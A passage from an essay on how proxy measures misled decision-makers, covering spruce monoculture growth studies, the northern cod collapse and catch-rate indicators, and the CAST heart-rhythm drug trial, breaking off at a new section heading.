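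Much else had changed too, and the 2014 study by Pretzsch and colleagues lists the main candidates. Central Europe has warmed, and at the four weather stations they used, the growing season lengthened by 22 days over 110 years. The air contains more carbon dioxide. Rain and dust also deposit more nitrogen, which fertilizes trees; the average rose from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year in 1900 to more than 9 in the early 2000s. In simulations of forest growth, changes in climate could not fully account for the trend, but climate and air chemistry together could. Villagers have also stopped raking up fallen leaves and needles, which used to remove nutrients from the forest.

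All of these could raise growth on worn soil as well as on good soil. If repeated crops of spruce had reduced growth by some percentage and environmental changes had raised it by another, the two effects would multiply, and measurements from the plots would show only their product. The table shows combinations that would each produce the 18 percent rise in spruce growth between 1915 and 2015.

| Effect of repeated spruce crops | Effect of the environment | Observed change |
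|---|---|---|
| none | +18% | +18% |
| −10% | +31% | +18% |
| −20% | +48% | +18% |
| −30% | +69% | +18% |

Beech growth rose by 75 percent over the same period, which makes the bottom rows less far-fetched than they may look. This does not prove that spruce reduced its own growth by damaging the soil, because the two species may respond differently to warmth and nitrogen, and the beech plots were also pure stands. But the effect of repeated spruce planting is not identifiable from the growth trend alone, so rising growth does not rule out a soil loss of the size Plochmann described.

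Nitrogen pollution may have partly repaired the damage as well as hidden it. If spruce had depleted the soil's nutrients, nitrogen from the air would have replaced some of what was missing. In that case the decline Plochmann described was real, and it might return if the air became cleaner.

Researchers could separate these effects by comparing neighbouring stands that grow at the same time, like plot C and its neighbours. For example, they could plant spruce in the same year on two neighbouring sites with similar original soil, one that had already carried two crops of spruce and one that had carried none.

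Comparisons of pure and mixed stands come fairly close to this design. Pretzsch and colleagues report that in long-term experiments in Central Europe, mixtures of two species produced 11 to 30 percent more stem wood than neighbouring pure stands of the same species did on average. Mixtures of spruce and beech produced 21 percent more. The compared plots had the same site, age and treatment, so neither warming nor nitrogen can explain the difference. Results varied widely between experiments, and in some the mixture produced less.

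These figures support the case for mixed forests less strongly than they seem to. They compare each mixture with the average of the two pure stands, but an owner may care more about the better one. If pure spruce produced 14 cubic metres per hectare a year and pure beech 8, an even mixture that beat their average by 21 percent would produce 13.3, still less than spruce alone. Mixtures also produce more partly because species with different growth habits can share light and space and grow closer together. That could happen on healthy soil, so the experiments do not show that spruce wears soil out from one generation to the next.

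### Pine in South Australia and other second crops

The clearest case of second-crop decline comes from South Australia, where foresters planted radiata pine from the early 1900s and began replanting in the mid-1930s. In 1966 the forester Keeves reported that second crops were growing about 30 percent more slowly, on average, than first crops. The state depended on these plantations for its timber, and according to FAO, the report alarmed foresters and prompted much research.

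Early attempts at a cure failed. In the early 1970s researchers tried intensive weed control and a balanced fertilizer, which worked so well that in 1976 the state prescribed the treatment for all second plantings, despite its cost. Further work traced most of the decline to burning the branches and other debris left after felling, which destroyed organic matter that the next crop needed. Foresters began to crush the debris and leave it on the ground. With these changes and better planting stock, second and third crops eventually grew substantially better than the first.

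This is continual correction at its most successful. A working remedy came about ten years after Keeves's report and about 40 years after the first replanting. The South Australians had several advantages: radiata pine grows quickly, people knew how well the first crop had done, and foresters could try different treatments on different plots instead of arguing over one long history.

The Australian reports led researchers to start measuring pine plantations in Swaziland in 1968. These were also pure stands, on rotations of only 15 to 17 years, and the plots received no fertilizer, but foresters left the felling debris in place. On the main soil type, the third crop contained 11 percent more wood than the second. On a small area of phosphate-poor soil, growth fell from the first crop to the second but did not fall again. In China, foresters working with Chinese fir often removed or burned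 all the organic matter on a site. Some studies there found that growth fell by about 10 percent from the first crop to the second and by up to a further 40 percent from the second to the third.

Together these cases suggest that what foresters do with branches, litter and soil can matter more than whether they grow one species. Scott reports that German foresters cleared away dead wood as well as planting spruce, but he mainly blames the forest's uniformity. The FAO review also mentions another way a decline could stay hidden. Eucalyptus growers in Brazil keep replacing their trees with better-bred ones, so yields might keep rising even if the land were deteriorating.

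### Drought and bark beetles since 2018

Pure spruce can reduce soil fertility, and Scott argues that a forest of one species and one age is also fragile. He reasons that a storm that fells one tree is likely to fell its neighbours, and that insects that specialize in spruce find an unlimited supply of it. In a mixed forest, a pest that kills the oaks may spare the lindens. He also quotes Plochmann, who observed that trees planted in pure stands outside their natural habitat become weaker and less able to resist their enemies.

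Central Europe had a series of hot, dry years starting in 2018. Drought weakened the spruce, and bark beetles killed it across large parts of Germany. According to the national forest inventories, spruce covered about 25 percent of Germany's forest area in 2012 and about 21 percent in 2022, by which time pine had replaced it as the most common species.

The studies of faster growth could not have predicted this. The surveys in the 2023 study by Pretzsch and colleagues end in 2016. In the 2014 study, Pretzsch and colleagues deliberately excluded plots damaged by storms or bark beetles. That was sensible for measuring how fast healthy stands grow, but it means the results describe spruce that survived. An owner needs to know both how fast the trees grow and how likely they are to live until harvest, because growth can improve while survival gets worse.

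The recent losses do not isolate the effect of planting spruce in uniform stands either. The drought would have harmed some spruce in any arrangement, and much of the damage may be due to planting a tree suited to cool mountains on warm, low ground. Warming, which had earlier helped spruce grow faster, also helped kill it.

### Objections from within forestry and to Scott

Some foresters were already warning in the 1880s, before Wiedemann, that pure stands in German forests were suffering from disease and exhausting the soil. This was about one spruce rotation after the conversion had begun in earnest. A movement for "biological" forest management emerged in the German-speaking countries at about the same time. Its members complained that the profession relied too much on mathematics and paid too little attention to the soil and the particular site.

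Henrik Hesselman, who worked at Sweden's state institute for forestry research from 1902 and later directed it, took up these ideas. He studied humus, the layer of decaying matter on the forest floor, and concluded that mixing beech with conifers improved it. In 1922 he condemned the pure conifer stands planted on old beech land in southern Sweden. He wanted industrial forestry to produce the highest yields that Swedish forests could sustain, and he recommended clear-felling in the far north because he thought the soil there needed sunlight to release its nitrogen. He regarded uniform planting as a failure of rational management because it ignored differences between sites.

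Knowledge of what the tables left out therefore survived in the profession that had drawn them up, but it had less influence on what foresters did. Scott describes how German foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, reintroducing spiders and raising ant colonies, while they went on planting a single species of conifer. In Sweden, foresters turned decisively to pure stands after the Second World War, when machines and artificial fertilizer made mixtures seem unnecessary, and better evidence alone would probably not have stopped them.

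Germans chiefly associate the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, with the early 1980s, when many people feared that air pollution was killing forests of every kind. Scott misleadingly says that the word entered German to describe the worst failures of pure conifer stands. The botanist Otto Kandler (1994), in *Vierzehn Jahre Waldschadensdiskussion*, found that the fears about pollution had not come true. Annual surveys showed that the condition of tree crowns fluctuated by region and year, without any general fall in growth. The 1980s episode is therefore poor evidence that soil under spruce slowly becomes exhausted.

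In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) accepts Scott's facts about the forests but questions his choice of example. He asks why Scott opened with German forestry rather than English farming a century or so earlier, when systematic experiments taught farmers which crop rotations and soil treatments would sustain high yields. An author who wants to show that simplification fails can choose a case in which it did, so we cannot tell from the German forests how often such schemes go wrong.

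The length of the harvest cycle may explain some of the difference between good and bad outcomes, whatever the planners' attitude. An English farmer who exhausts a field may see the result within a few harvests and can try something else the next year, but a German forester who exhausts a wood may die before the second crop is tall enough to show the damage.

DeLong mainly complains that Scott repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot use what people on the spot know, while giving Hayek little credit. He also calls Scott's claim that markets standardize as harmfully as states do "at best undemonstrated". The forests lend that claim some support. By Scott's account, the state's foresters and commercial owners wanted much the same thing, and the first spruce crop made plenty of money. A private owner with a good price for timber and no record of the soil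 would also have had good reason to plant spruce.

### Which evidence foresters kept

The most serious gap is in the evidence about the forest that spruce replaced. Beckmann's coloured nails recorded the sizes of trees, but not the state of the soil or the undergrowth. By the time the research stations opened in the 1870s, foresters had been converting forests for decades. The stations' unthinned spruce plots are excellent controls for judging the effects of thinning, but they are still plantations, so they cannot show what would have happened if foresters had left the old mixed forest alone.

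Pretzsch and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 review that the network falls far short of representing mixed stands adequately, and they call for new experiments with different combinations of species. Such experiments are possible because the conversion was incomplete, and foresters can still plant Central European beech, oak and fir next to spruce and compare them. But foresters cannot recreate soil that has never carried a planted crop, so they can study it only if some survives where the reformers did not reach.

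Most of the surviving evidence came from public bodies with a long-term interest in timber. The research stations kept plots they could not profit from, and Saxony's finance ministry paid for Wiedemann's inquiry. Timber volume was an imperfect proxy, but the goal included timber for later generations, so anyone who kept measuring volume on the same ground could eventually compare the first crop with the second. No state office tracked the supply of fodder or medicinal bark, so there was no comparable record of what the villagers lost.

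Researchers also still use the old plots to study things that nobody knew about when the plots were set up, such as DNA in trees. In *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees*, Zhou, Schmied and colleagues (2025) used a beech experiment in Bavaria that foresters had divided in 1870 and 1871 into unthinned, moderately thinned and heavily thinned plots. They compared trees from the two thinned plots and found that faster-growing trees accumulated accidental changes in the chemical marks on their DNA more quickly.

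But these plots are expensive, and foresters have to leave them out of normal operations. Pretzsch and colleagues say that institutions have often given them up to save money, sometimes arguing that modern inventories make them unnecessary. An inventory covers the whole country, including stands that beetles have destroyed, but it cannot provide a century of records for a particular piece of ground. One trial near Schwabach, begun in 1927, compares Scots pines grown from seed from different regions. The pines from Bamberg produced less wood than the others for the first 50 years and then overtook them. A station that closed the trial in the 1970s would have recommended the wrong trees, although the trial has only one plot for each kind of seed, so chance may explain the result.

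## Northern cod: catch rates that stayed high while the stock fell

Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so fishery managers have to infer the size of a stock largely from what people catch. In the 1980s Canadian managers badly misjudged the size of the northern cod stock, which lives off southern Labrador and northeastern Newfoundland. In the century before 1950, the catch was some 250,000 tonnes a year. Then European trawlers arrived, and the annual catch rose to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling to 139,000 in 1978.

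Canada declared a 200-mile fishing zone in 1977 and took over most of the fishery. Its fisheries department planned to let fleets catch about a fifth of the exploitable stock each year so that the stock could recover. Quotas rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. A government task force expected Canada's quota to reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but the government closed the fishery in July 1992.

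In *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a briefing for the Canadian parliament, Emery (1992) put the spawning stock at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years before and 1.6 million thirty years before. In 1991 the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs directly and indirectly, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador.

### How the department estimated the stock

Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, explains the department's method. Scientists took all the cod born in one year, added up how many the fleets caught at each age, and added an allowance for natural deaths. Once the last of those fish had died, the total showed how many there had been at the start. For cod still alive, the scientists had to guess what share the fleets were taking, and the stock estimate depended heavily on that guess. In Harris's example, a catch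 of 150,000 tonnes implies a stock of 600,000 tonnes if the fleets take 25 percent of it, but a million if they take 15 percent.

Two indicators helped scientists estimate the size of the stock. The first, catch per unit of effort, was the weight of fish that trawlers caught per hour with the net on the bottom. It was a cheap proxy for abundance because crews already kept logbooks. The second was a research survey, in which a government vessel towed a standard net at randomly chosen stations. The survey was an independent measure because nobody gained by catching more fish on it, but in the mid-1980s it had only a few years of data.

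Murphy and Shelton (1997) report in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* that almost every year the department changed how it combined catch rates with the survey. For example, it relied on catch rates alone in 1983 and averaged the results from both in 1987.

### Why trawlers' catch rates can hide a decline

Suppose a sea is divided into 100 equal squares. An hour's tow brings up 1,000 kilograms of cod in a dense square, 250 in a medium one and 20 in a thin one. Trawler skippers know where the dense squares are and fish only there. As they remove cod, more cod move in from the surrounding water and refill the shoals.

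| Dense squares | Medium squares | Thin squares | Average tow over all squares (kg) | Average tow by trawlers (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 76 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 86 | 67 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 96 | 44 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The stock halves between the first row and the third, but the trawlers' catch rate does not change. When no cod are left in the surrounding water to replenish the shoals, the shoals disappear and the catch rate suddenly falls by 98 percent.

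The numbers of squares roughly follow the survey records analyzed in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (Hutchings 1996). Between 1981 and 1992, tows that caught between 100 and 500 kilograms fell from 22 percent of all tows to 2 percent, and tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 percent to 97 percent. Tows of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992 and then fell to zero. The survey had therefore recorded the thinning all along, but the change was easy to miss in a yearly average.

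Shoals make such an average very noisy. A survey that samples 20 of the 100 squares at random will miss both dense squares almost two-thirds of the time. In the first row of the table, a survey that misses both will average about 72 kilograms a tow. In the third row, a survey that hits one of them will average about 73, so half the stock could vanish with almost no change in the survey's average.

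Canadian crews were also getting better at fishing. Harris's panel estimated that the trawlers' efficiency rose sharply between 1980 and 1985, and concluded that the department had mistaken this for growth in the stock. To test the idea, the panel used catch rates alone to estimate how heavily the fleets were fishing in 1988. The estimate based on data from 1978 onward implied that fishing on its own would kill about 29 percent of the older cod in a year. The figure rose to about 43 percent when the panel used only data from 1985 onward, after the crews had done most of their learning.

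Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department, think critics have exaggerated the role of catch rates. They think the main error was joining the catch rates of foreign trawlers to those of the Canadian vessels that replaced them, a practice the department ended in 1985. They re-estimated the stock from survey data alone and found that catch rates followed it reasonably well from 1978 to 1988. From 1989, catch rates stayed high while the stock fell.

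They also reject a claim by Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers that catch rates varied roughly with the square root of the stock, which would make a 75 percent fall in the stock look like a 50 percent fall. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, accepts that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the department's assumption about how catch rates relate to the stock was a significant factor in the collapse. Even on this more favourable account, catch rates failed as a proxy for the stock in the last three years before the closure, when a warning was most needed.

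### The warnings and the reviews

Inshore fishers work from small boats with traps and gillnets, and depend on cod that migrate towards the coast to feed. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. They reported that the cod were fewer and smaller, and blamed offshore trawlers. In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned three biologists at Memorial University, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, to review the official figures. The biologists concluded that the department was overestimating the stock.

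In November of that year the department's scientific advisers discussed a working paper in which Winters reached a similar conclusion. Winters argued that the department had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s and that the resulting quotas explained the poor inshore catches. In 1987 the government set up a task group under the American fisheries scientist D. L. Alverson, but the group's estimate also proved much too high.

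Part of the error came from the survey, which was the independent measure. The 1986 survey found far more cod than the previous one, probably because the vessel sailed at a different time of year. Murphy and Shelton regard this as by far the largest cause of the inflated estimate in 1987. Catch rates had hardly changed that year, so in this case the proxy was more reliable than the survey.

Two more years of data and a better statistical method exposed the error. In January 1989 the department's scientists advised cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes. The minister, who wanted to limit job losses, set it at 235,000 and appointed a panel led by Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University. The panel found that the fleets had been fishing at least twice as hard as intended since 1977. The stock had still grown until 1984 because an unusually large number of young cod had joined it. The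 panel called for an immediate cut in fishing, but the government refused to cut the 1990 quota below about 199,000 tonnes.

From 1989 to 1991 the fleets, including foreign vessels outside the Canadian zone, took about 622,000 tonnes. If they had kept to the scientists' 125,000 a year, they would have taken 375,000. The department had found and corrected the fault in its measure three and a half years before the closure, so missing evidence cannot explain why quotas stayed so high after that.

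But nobody expected a collapse so soon. Harris's panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a report from just before the collapse, predicted that the stock would keep growing if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes, because the cod born in 1986 and 1987 seemed numerous. Those fish largely disappeared from the surveys between 1991 and 1993.

### What the inshore fishers knew

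Harris's panel held public hearings in 1989 and repeatedly heard "we told them so, but they wouldn't listen." The fishers were right that the official figures were too high. After the collapse, researchers collected fishers' accounts of the years 1980 to 1991. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000), catch rates had fallen by 40 percent in traps and 75 percent in gillnets, even though people were using finer mesh and larger traps and leaving their gillnets in the water for longer. Such accounts depend on memory, but they record how much harder people had to work for their fish, which landings cannot show.

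Fishers were less reliable on when the decline began. Murphy and Shelton dispute the common account that fishers correctly saw the stock shrinking in the early 1980s. By later estimates, the number of cod aged three or more grew to about 1.6 times its 1980 level by 1985. The poor inshore catches were largely due to the small number of cod born in 1976 and 1977, and catches recovered when larger generations arrived. In 1990 inshore boats landed 113,000 tonnes, as much as in 1982. Trap fishing boomed until shortly before the closure, partly because traps catch young cod and partly because people were setting more traps. Gillnets catch older fish, and their catch rates off southeastern Newfoundland fell steadily from about 1987.

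This knowledge had little influence partly because the department could not include it in its calculations. Most inshore boats were under 35 feet long and kept no logbooks. Fish plants filled in a slip for each purchase, which recorded the weight of the fish but not the time spent catching them. The department eventually added a box for effort, but people seldom filled it in, and when they did, the statistics branch left the figure out of the database. As a result, most of the evidence that could have supported the fishers was never collected.

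The department's scientists tried the average catch per slip as a substitute. It peaked in 1982 and then declined, most clearly in the northern areas, but they dropped it after 1988, apparently because fishers had begun to spread one catch over several slips. Inshore fishers were also competing with the trawler companies for quota, which gave officials a reason to discount what they said. Harris put more weight on the department's "emotional and intellectual commitment" to the idea that its strategy was working. The panel thought that without this commitment, the fishers' growing scepticism might have prompted a closer look at known weaknesses in the figures.

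At the hearings, fishers also argued that some knowledge cannot go into a mathematical model and that this is no reason to scorn it. Harris agreed that local experience mattered, but the panel advised turning some of it into numbers by compiling a catch-rate index for the inshore fleet.

### Cold water as a rival explanation

The waters off Newfoundland were unusually cold when the cod disappeared, and some people hoped that nature was to blame. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) links the collapse of the region's marine life to extreme cold and overfishing. It estimates that natural mortality peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, high enough to kill more than nine in ten of the older cod each year even without fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. The spawning stock kept falling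 until 1995, well after the fishery closed.

But scientists don't observe most natural deaths. They infer them from fish that disappear without being recorded as caught, so unreported catches can look like natural deaths unless a model allows for them. Hutchings and Ferguson estimate that unreported inshore catches may have trebled by the late 1980s and early 1990s. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, also point out that the first analyses to blame natural deaths assumed that the survey's errors for different ages and years were independent. That assumption is false if a single year's survey overcounts or undercounts cod of every age.

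Comparisons with other places and times favour overfishing as the explanation for the collapse. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1996) examined 20 cod stocks and found very heavy fishing in the years before they collapsed, while poor survival of young fish did not match the timing of the collapses. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021) note that northern cod lived through similar cold from the 1850s to the 1930s with no discernible effect on catches. Cold may still have contributed to the collapse, because a large stock may survive conditions that a depleted one cannot.

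Cold may also have harmed the cod by making them easier to catch. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) note that large areas remained warm enough for cod, but the fish may have crowded into them. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod*, argue that cod moved south in response to climate, the loss of capelin and the long-term effects of fishing. Cod caught in the south in the early 1990s had as many vertebrae as northern cod and could produce as much natural antifreeze, which is consistent with such a move. Survey results and commercial catches both rose there while the whole stock declined. Hutchings disagrees because he found no southward shift in the survey data. If the fish did move, a survey confined to the south would have been as misleading as the trawlers' logbooks.

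### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a slower way of losing evidence, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists tends to take the stock it first saw as normal and to measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts, the stock is smaller, so its baseline is lower. This can happen even when the old records survive, if people stop consulting them.

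Schijns, Pauly and colleagues tested how much the starting date matters for northern cod, using reconstructed catches from 1508 to 2019 and a simple model of stock growth. If B is the weight of the stock and C is the year's catch, next year's stock is B + rB(1 − B/k) − C. The growth rate of a small stock is r, and k is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock stops growing. The stock adds the most weight per year at half of k, so managers often aim for that level.

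The full record gave an estimated carrying capacity of 6.0 million tonnes (range 4.0 to 8.9 million), and the data since 1970 gave 3.0 million (2.0 to 4.4 million). A manager who knew only the recent decades would therefore aim to rebuild the stock to 1.5 million tonnes instead of 3 million. However, the ranges overlap, and the sea may really support fewer cod than it once did. The estimate from the full record also assumes that the stock was nearly untouched in 1508.

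Old catch records show only what people took, and researchers have to estimate the rest with a model. An area closed to fishing could allow a more direct comparison, much as unthinned plots do for foresters. If managers had closed part of the fishing grounds in 1980 and surveyed both parts, a decline caused by heavy fishing would have appeared first in the open part, while one caused by cold water would have appeared in both. But cod migrate over long distances, so trawlers elsewhere would have caught fish from the closed part. For the comparison to work, the closed area would have to be large enough to protect some cod for most of the year, and the fleets would have to give up the catch from it.

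### The reopened fishery

The government expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted 32. Small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years, and the commercial fishery reopened in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that there were 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod at the start of 2026, up from 338,000 two years earlier, and now places the stock in its "Healthy Zone". The 2026 estimate is still about a third of the 1.6 million tonnes that Emery reported for the early 1960s, though the two figures come from different methods.

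Part of the improvement comes from a change in the standard. In a 2021 update, the department put the stock at 48 percent of the limit below which a stock counts as critical. Its latest assessment puts the stock in 2022 at 120 percent of the limit, yet also describes the spawning stock as stable from 2016 to 2024. Between the two reports, the department adopted a new method and a new limit. The limit and the Healthy Zone threshold both depend on estimates such as natural mortality and cod weight at a given age, and changes in some of these estimates have since lowered the limit and the threshold. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve more than the amount of fish justifies. The lower standard may be right, since capelin have never returned to their old numbers. But if heavy fishing helped make the sea less productive, a standard based on present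 conditions treats some of the damage as normal.

In June 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Its *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12 percent, which would be about 65,000 tonnes. For removals of roughly that size, the department's scientists estimated a 44 percent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 percent chance that it will be back in the critical zone. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) objected to the increase.

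The indicators also disagree again. Scientists tag cod and ask fishers to return the tags, so bigger catches should bring in more tags. Catches have risen since 2020, but tag returns have not. This could mean that the fleets are taking a smaller share of a larger stock, or that fewer people send in the tags. The department discloses that it has left tag returns since 2020 out of its model until it finds the cause. Taken at face value, the tags suggest lighter fishing, so leaving them out does not obviously make the stock look healthier. But the department also used tag returns to estimate the recreational catch, which nobody measures directly. It has published no estimate of that catch for any year since 2019, and in May 2026 it opened the recreational fishery seven days a week.

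## Heart rhythm drugs that passed their measure and killed patients

Doctors can see what a drug does by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and comparing them with the rest, whereas fishery managers could not easily have left half of the northern cod alone. In the late 1980s researchers tested two heart rhythm drugs this way. Both removed irregular heartbeats as intended, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients who took a placebo.

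### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack damages the heart muscle and often leaves it prone to extra beats, which come too early and start in the lower chambers. Most people with extra beats notice little or nothing, but doctors worried about the beats because they predicted death. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, 8 to 15 percent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that a disturbed heart rhythm (an arrhythmia) had caused them.

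Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that patients with frequent extra beats were at higher risk even after researchers allowed for how well their hearts pumped. This suggested that the extra beats were more than a sign of a badly damaged heart. Recordings from some patients who died while wearing portable heart monitors also suggested that an extra beat could set off the fatal rhythm.

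Several drugs removed the extra beats, which a doctor could confirm with a day's recording. Nobody could confirm that a drug had prolonged a particular patient's life, so extra beats became a proxy for the risk of death. Drug regulators call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how this proxy became official. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies held a conference to decide what evidence new rhythm drugs would need. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had financial support from several of the companies. Participants disagreed openly, and several FDA members acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients, but the conference still chose it as the measure. Companies could then win approval without running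 trials large enough to count deaths, so most of the evidence that could have exposed the fault was never collected.

Flecainide came to market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. According to Maloney, doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats.

### Why ordinary practice could not reveal the harm

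In the trial that eventually revealed the drugs' harm, about 8 percent of the patients taking them died within ten months, compared with 3.5 percent of those on placebo. A cardiologist with 20 patients on the drugs would have seen one or two deaths instead of one or none. No doctor could detect that difference, especially among patients who were known to be at risk and whose heart recordings had improved.

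Pooling the experience of many doctors would not have helped much. The treated patients' death rate of 8 percent in ten months is about 10 percent a year, within the 8 to 15 percent that doctors expected of heart attack survivors in general. The surprising figure was the one-year death rate on placebo, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) puts at 3.9 percent, low by the standard of earlier studies. If the researchers had compared the treated patients with past death rates instead of a placebo group, the drugs would have looked harmless. Drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs, but Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that these showed no sign of the danger.

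A small British trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, came close to finding the danger in 1980. Hampton (2015), in the James Lind Library's *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*, recalls that he and his colleagues wanted to know whether the drug suppressed arrhythmias, and it did. Nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The researchers were not particularly worried, because they had expected an overall death rate of about 10 percent. They had not planned to compare deaths, so they attributed the difference to chance.

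The recordings from this trial looked good partly because they covered only the patients who remained. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that in the sixth week, 2 of 24 lorcainide patients had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But the lorcainide group had started with 48 patients, of whom nine had died and 15 had dropped out. A drug that killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias would improve the average recording among those left.

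Several journals rejected the lorcainide results, and Hampton's group did not publish them until 1993. By then other researchers had found warning signs by combining the results of small trials. A 1983 review found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. In a 1988 review of 14 trials of an older drug, lidocaine, the odds of early death were about a third higher with treatment, though the result was also compatible with no effect. Hampton thinks the nine deaths among patients given lorcainide would have strengthened the warning had they been published earlier.

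### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study of 500 patients from 1982 to 1986. The study showed that doctors could recruit suitable patients and suppress their extra beats, but it was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full trial started enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients.

Patients could join between six days and two years after a heart attack if they had at least six extra beats an hour and somewhat weakened hearts. The trial excluded patients with severe symptoms or more dangerous arrhythmias. In an initial run-in phase, doctors openly gave every patient one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and adjusted the treatment. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the institute, defines success as at least 80 percent fewer extra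 beats and at least 90 percent fewer short runs of rapid beats.

By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in phase, and only the 1,727 who had met the standard went on to the main comparison. The investigators randomly assigned each one either to keep taking a drug that had worked or to switch to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The encainide and flecainide part of the trial had 1,455 patients, and the moricizine part had 272.

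All 1,727 randomized patients had therefore already passed the measure, which was whether the drugs suppressed their extra beats. Further recordings would only have made the placebo patients look worse. The investigators could find the fault only by comparing how many people in each group survived.

In April 1989 the trial's independent safety board examined the figures, and the investigators stopped the part of the trial testing encainide and flecainide. Patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first count, and Journal Watch (1991) summarizes the final one.

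| Result | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, 1989 report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Patients, 1991 report | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause, 1991 report | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, 1991 report | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

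In the 1989 figures, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The chairman of the trial's steering committee told the Los Angeles Times that he was "truly stunned and shocked" (*2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*). Milder problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted anyone either.

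The usual explanation is that the drugs changed the relation between extra beats and death, the third of Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways a proxy can fail. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, slowed signals can circle back and start a fatal rhythm, even while the drug suppresses the isolated extra beats that doctors were counting.

During the trial's run-in phase every patient took a drug, so nobody could tell whether the treatment caused the deaths in those first weeks. Moricizine showed no significant excess of deaths in the 1989 data, and the investigators continued to test it in a second trial, this time with a comparison group from the first day. In the first two weeks of that trial, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ...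 then CAST-II* reports that the second trial was stopped because of this early excess and because moricizine had little chance of improving long-term survival.

### The dispute over the placebo group

Before the results were known, some ethicists objected to giving half of the patients a placebo. The patients were at risk of sudden death, the drugs removed a known warning sign, and many doctors already prescribed them. These ethicists thought the investigators were withholding treatment from sick people to satisfy a scientific standard.

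The reply is that a doctor can withhold a benefit only if it exists, and nobody had shown that these drugs saved lives. No earlier trial of a rhythm drug other than beta-blockers had found a significant benefit, and several had failed to show even a favourable trend, according to the registry entry. According to an essay on placebos in the James Lind Library, patients with serious conditions should not go without effective treatment, but it is unhelpful to turn this into an objection to placebos as such. The trial also excluded the patients with the strongest claim to treatment, and the safety board could stop it early.

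The reply was sound in this case, but it depends on someone doubting the measure while it is still acceptable to do so. As more doctors came to believe in suppression, a placebo group would have looked more like neglect, and fewer patients would have agreed to join one. Wider acceptance of a proxy can therefore make it harder to arrange the comparison that would test it. Hospitals face a similar objection if they leave some patients without a risk score to check the score.

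The experiment restored the missing comparison, but it exposed patients to harm. Of the patients on encainide and flecainide, 63 died, compared with about 26 who would have died at the placebo rate. If the drugs had worked as most doctors expected, the extra deaths would have been in the placebo group.

### How many people the drugs had already killed

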